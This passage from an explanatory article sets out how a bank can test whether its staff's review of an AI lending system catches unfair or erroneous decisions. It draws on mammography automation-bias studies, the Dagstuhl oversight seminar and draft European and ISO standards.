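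The formula assumes that the 92 results are independent. Showing the same nine or ten files to each of ten employees would produce about as many results but much less information, for the same reason as with the 12 mammograms. If each employee gets a different set of files, the bank learns about the team as a whole but very little about any one member.

The bank should also report refusals and approvals separately, because a respectable average across both could hide the fact that nobody examines the refusals. In its work on recruitment, the ICO observes that a hiring manager may consider a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, yet reject another with a click because of a low automated score.

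### The person, the system and both together

A high catch rate doesn't show that the arrangement is better than its alternatives. The employee in the example illustrates the danger Huq described. They leave 20 breaches in place and add 48 wrong overrides, which raises the number of wrong outputs from the system's 50 to 68.

The count treats all mistakes as equally bad, though. If the breaches are discriminatory refusals and the wrong overrides are small loans to slightly risky applicants, most people would accept the exchange. Since the employee prevents 30 breaches at the cost of 48 wrong overrides, review is worthwhile if a breach is more than

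48 / 30 = 1.6

times as bad as a wrong override. The bank should settle on such a weight before it sees the results.

A test also has to measure how the employee would do without the system. Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms shown with correct and incorrect suggestions, so their study does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images unaided. In a July 2026 study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The test set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. For these, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking also showed that readers looked at these images slightly less intently when using the AI.

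On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, however, the readers did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39% compared with 21% when they worked alone. So reviewers can resist one type of error and give in to another, and the overall effect in practice depends on how often each type occurs. The test set contained far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see. Every reader also worked unaided first, so some of the difference could come from the order. A bank can avoid this problem by having half of its employees judge a file with the score and half without it, then swapping the groups for the next file.

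A bank that claims more for its oversight needs a more demanding test. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly ambitious forms of effective oversight: people take over when the system fails, they detect its errors, or they and the system together outperform either alone. A bank that claims only the first can run a drill in which the system goes down on a busy morning. A bank that claims the third has to compare people alone, the system alone, and the two together on the same cases.

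### Patterns, complaints and second looks

Reviewers can do well on single files and still make the overall pattern less fair. Suppose a system approves 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 equally qualified women, a demographic parity ratio of 0.80. Reviewers then turn 50 of the men's refusals and 20 of the women's into approvals. Each of these decisions may be defensible, but the ratio is now

0.42 / 0.55 = 0.76.

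The bank can discover this only if it keeps the system's original output as well as the final decision. It can then calculate the ratio before and after review, for the whole team and for each employee.

Complaints provide evidence about real applicants, but only those who object. If reviewers let 20 breaches through and one applicant in ten complains, the bank will hear of two, so a low number of complaints is not very reassuring. The bank could also pick 100 refused applicants at random and have someone who has not seen the score reassess them. The share of these refusals that the bank reverses is a much better guide to what happens to people who don't complain.

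Upheld complaints are most useful for improving the seeded test. If several complaints concern refusals of people on parental leave, but no seeded file has involved parental leave, the bank's catch rate doesn't cover one of its actual problems.

### Who decides what counts as a breach

The researchers had a correct rating for each mammogram, but there is no such reference for fairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum question whether a monitoring tool succeeds if it detects only one kind of unfairness. A bank should therefore report results for a particular rule, for example that its employees caught 60% of breaches of its policy on payments to relatives, rather than 60% of "unfair outputs".

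Somebody with the authority to apply the chosen standard has to label the seeded files first. For example, a panel that includes a lawyer and people who have themselves been refused credit could judge each file independently, and the bank could keep those on which nearly everyone agrees. But this makes the test easier than the job. If employees catch 80% of 60 clear breaches and 30% of 40 subtle ones, their overall rate is

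(48 + 12) / 100 = 60%,

while a test with only the clear cases would have given 80%. Files on which the panel is split can still be useful. The bank can give the same one to several employees and see whether they agree, or whether they refer it to a senior colleague, which may well be the best response.

Some breaches are harder to catch because they depend on the system's reasons. If the screen looks the same whether debts or a postcode caused a refusal, the employee can't catch postcode refusals more often than they wrongly override debt refusals, except by luck. Their *d′* for this kind of breach is zero, however careful they are. The bank then needs to change the screen or test the system directly, because more training for the employee won't help.

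Some breaches show up only in the pattern across many decisions. To test whether the analyst would catch one, the bank could alter a copy of last month's data so that women's approval rate drops by ten points, put it on the analyst's dashboard and measure how long the analyst takes to raise the alarm.

A breach of process may not show in the letter to the applicant, so the bank cannot test for one by planting a faulty letter. The closest substitute is to plant an invented applicant, who could explain that her income fell last year because she was nursing her father. If twenty such applicants get refusals that ignore their explanations, the bank can be fairly sure that its employees are not considering what applicants tell them. Letters that mention the father are weaker evidence that employees are considering the explanations, since a language model may have written the letters. Asking the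 employee the next day what the applicant said would be more revealing.

### What the Dagstuhl seminar proposed

In the summer of 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law spent a week on human oversight at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes what a working group on evaluation wanted to measure.

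| Level | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Documentation, overall indicators of success, costs |
| Oversight staff | Knowledge of the field, the AI model and the oversight task; motivation; efficiency; mental workload |
| AI system | Performance with and without oversight |
| Support tools | How easy they are to interpret, how well they detect problems, how well they predict |
| Interventions | Whether they work, how long a problem takes to resolve, whether staff follow the protocol |

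Only some of these measures show whether oversight stops bad outputs, while the others are more useful for explaining a poor result. If employees catch only 40% of seeded breaches but know the lending policy by heart, more policy training is unlikely to help, and the bank might look at their workload instead. The group also favoured comparing different designs and combining numbers with qualitative methods such as interviews.

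The group set no pass marks. Another working group, which focused on law, concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement. Participants also planned a software toolkit to make oversight testable.

The framework that grew out of the seminar comes with a template for documenting an arrangement before anyone tests it. Gaube and colleagues divide it into three parts:

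- *The task.* The bank describes the goals and risks of its lending, the system's inputs, outputs and known failure modes, the staff who use it and the rules they work under.
- *The oversight.* For each level of oversight, the bank records its purpose and risks, the tools and how they might fail, who the overseers are and what they may decide, and how they report problems.
- *The process.* The bank states which signals overseers monitor and how often, how they assess risk, how they decide and record their reasons, and what interventions they can make.

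The template has a field for measurable outcomes of oversight, such as lower error rates. A bank can enter outcomes it only hopes for, so a completed template is best read as a list of claims to test. If the bank writes that employees notice odd scores for people with irregular incomes, it can include such scores in its next batch of seeded files and check whether employees notice them.

### Draft standards

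Technical standards could eventually make such tests routine. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency issued a guideline on human oversight (AESIA, 2025) to help organisations until the European standards were ready. The planned European standard then covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, but its drafters have since divided it. The part on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026.

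The part on human oversight followed on 7 August. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition from the German standards body DIN, covers retrospective review, interventions triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. It has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for bringing the system to a safe state. It also has a clause on testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the AI Act's duty to enable awareness of it. The clause takes up less than a page, so it is unlikely to specify a test in much detail. The comment period ended on 7 October, and DIN still lists the text as a draft.

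The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to DIN. A supplier may test for automation bias with rested volunteers who review 40 files in a morning, but the result may not hold for a bank employee who reviews 300 a day. The bank would have to repeat the test under its own conditions.

An international draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), offers guidance on human oversight for organisations of all types. Its comment period ended in February 2026.

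### A protocol for the loan desk

For every application, the bank should record the system's version and its original output, what the employee saw, which documents they opened and for how long, the final decision and the reasons for it. It should also record any complaint and its result. Without the original output, the bank cannot tell what the review changed.

Before the first test, the directors have to decide how many breaches they will tolerate after review. Suppose they settle on 1% of outputs. If a share *b* of the system's outputs are breaches, the catch rate has to be at least

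1 − 0.01 / *b*.

At *b* = 5%, this is 80%, so the employee who caught 30 of 50 (60%) would fall well short. Experts would have to re-examine about 456 ordinary outputs chosen at random to estimate *b* to within two percentage points.

If employees catch 80 or more of the 92 seeded breaches, their true catch rate is very probably at least 80%. If they catch 65 or fewer, it is very probably below 80%. From 66 to 79, the result is unclear because of chance, and the bank could have a second employee check every refusal and could repeat the test within a month.

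| What the bank does | How often | What should stop the system's use |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds 92 faulty files and 100 sound ones | Before launch, every quarter, and after any change to the model, screen, workload or team | Employees catch 65 or fewer of the faulty files |
| Re-examines 456 random outputs | Before launch, every year, and after each model update | More than 1% of outputs are still breaches after review |
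| Compares groups' approval rates before and after review | Every month | A gap exceeds the agreed limit and nobody can justify it |
| Presses the stop button in a drill | Twice a year | Refusals continue to go out |
| Reviews complaints and reassesses 100 random refusals | Every month | The bank confirms that it refused somebody on an unlawful ground |

The last rule is strict because a system that refuses one person for living in the wrong district has probably done the same to others. If employees override more than, say, ten of the 100 files without faults, the bank should find out why, but it need not stop the system for that alone.

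These numbers suit a bank with many thousands of applications. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that experiments require time and expertise that small firms may lack, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat them. A small lender could share seeded files with others that use the same software, as long as each tests its own staff.

Testing less often has a cost too. If an employee's catch rate fell to 60% just after a successful test, then over a quarter with 18,000 files

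18,000 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 360

breaches would get past them before the next one. So when a test fails, the bank should do more than switch the system off and have people assess new applications without the score. It should also reopen the refusals it has sent since the last test it passed.
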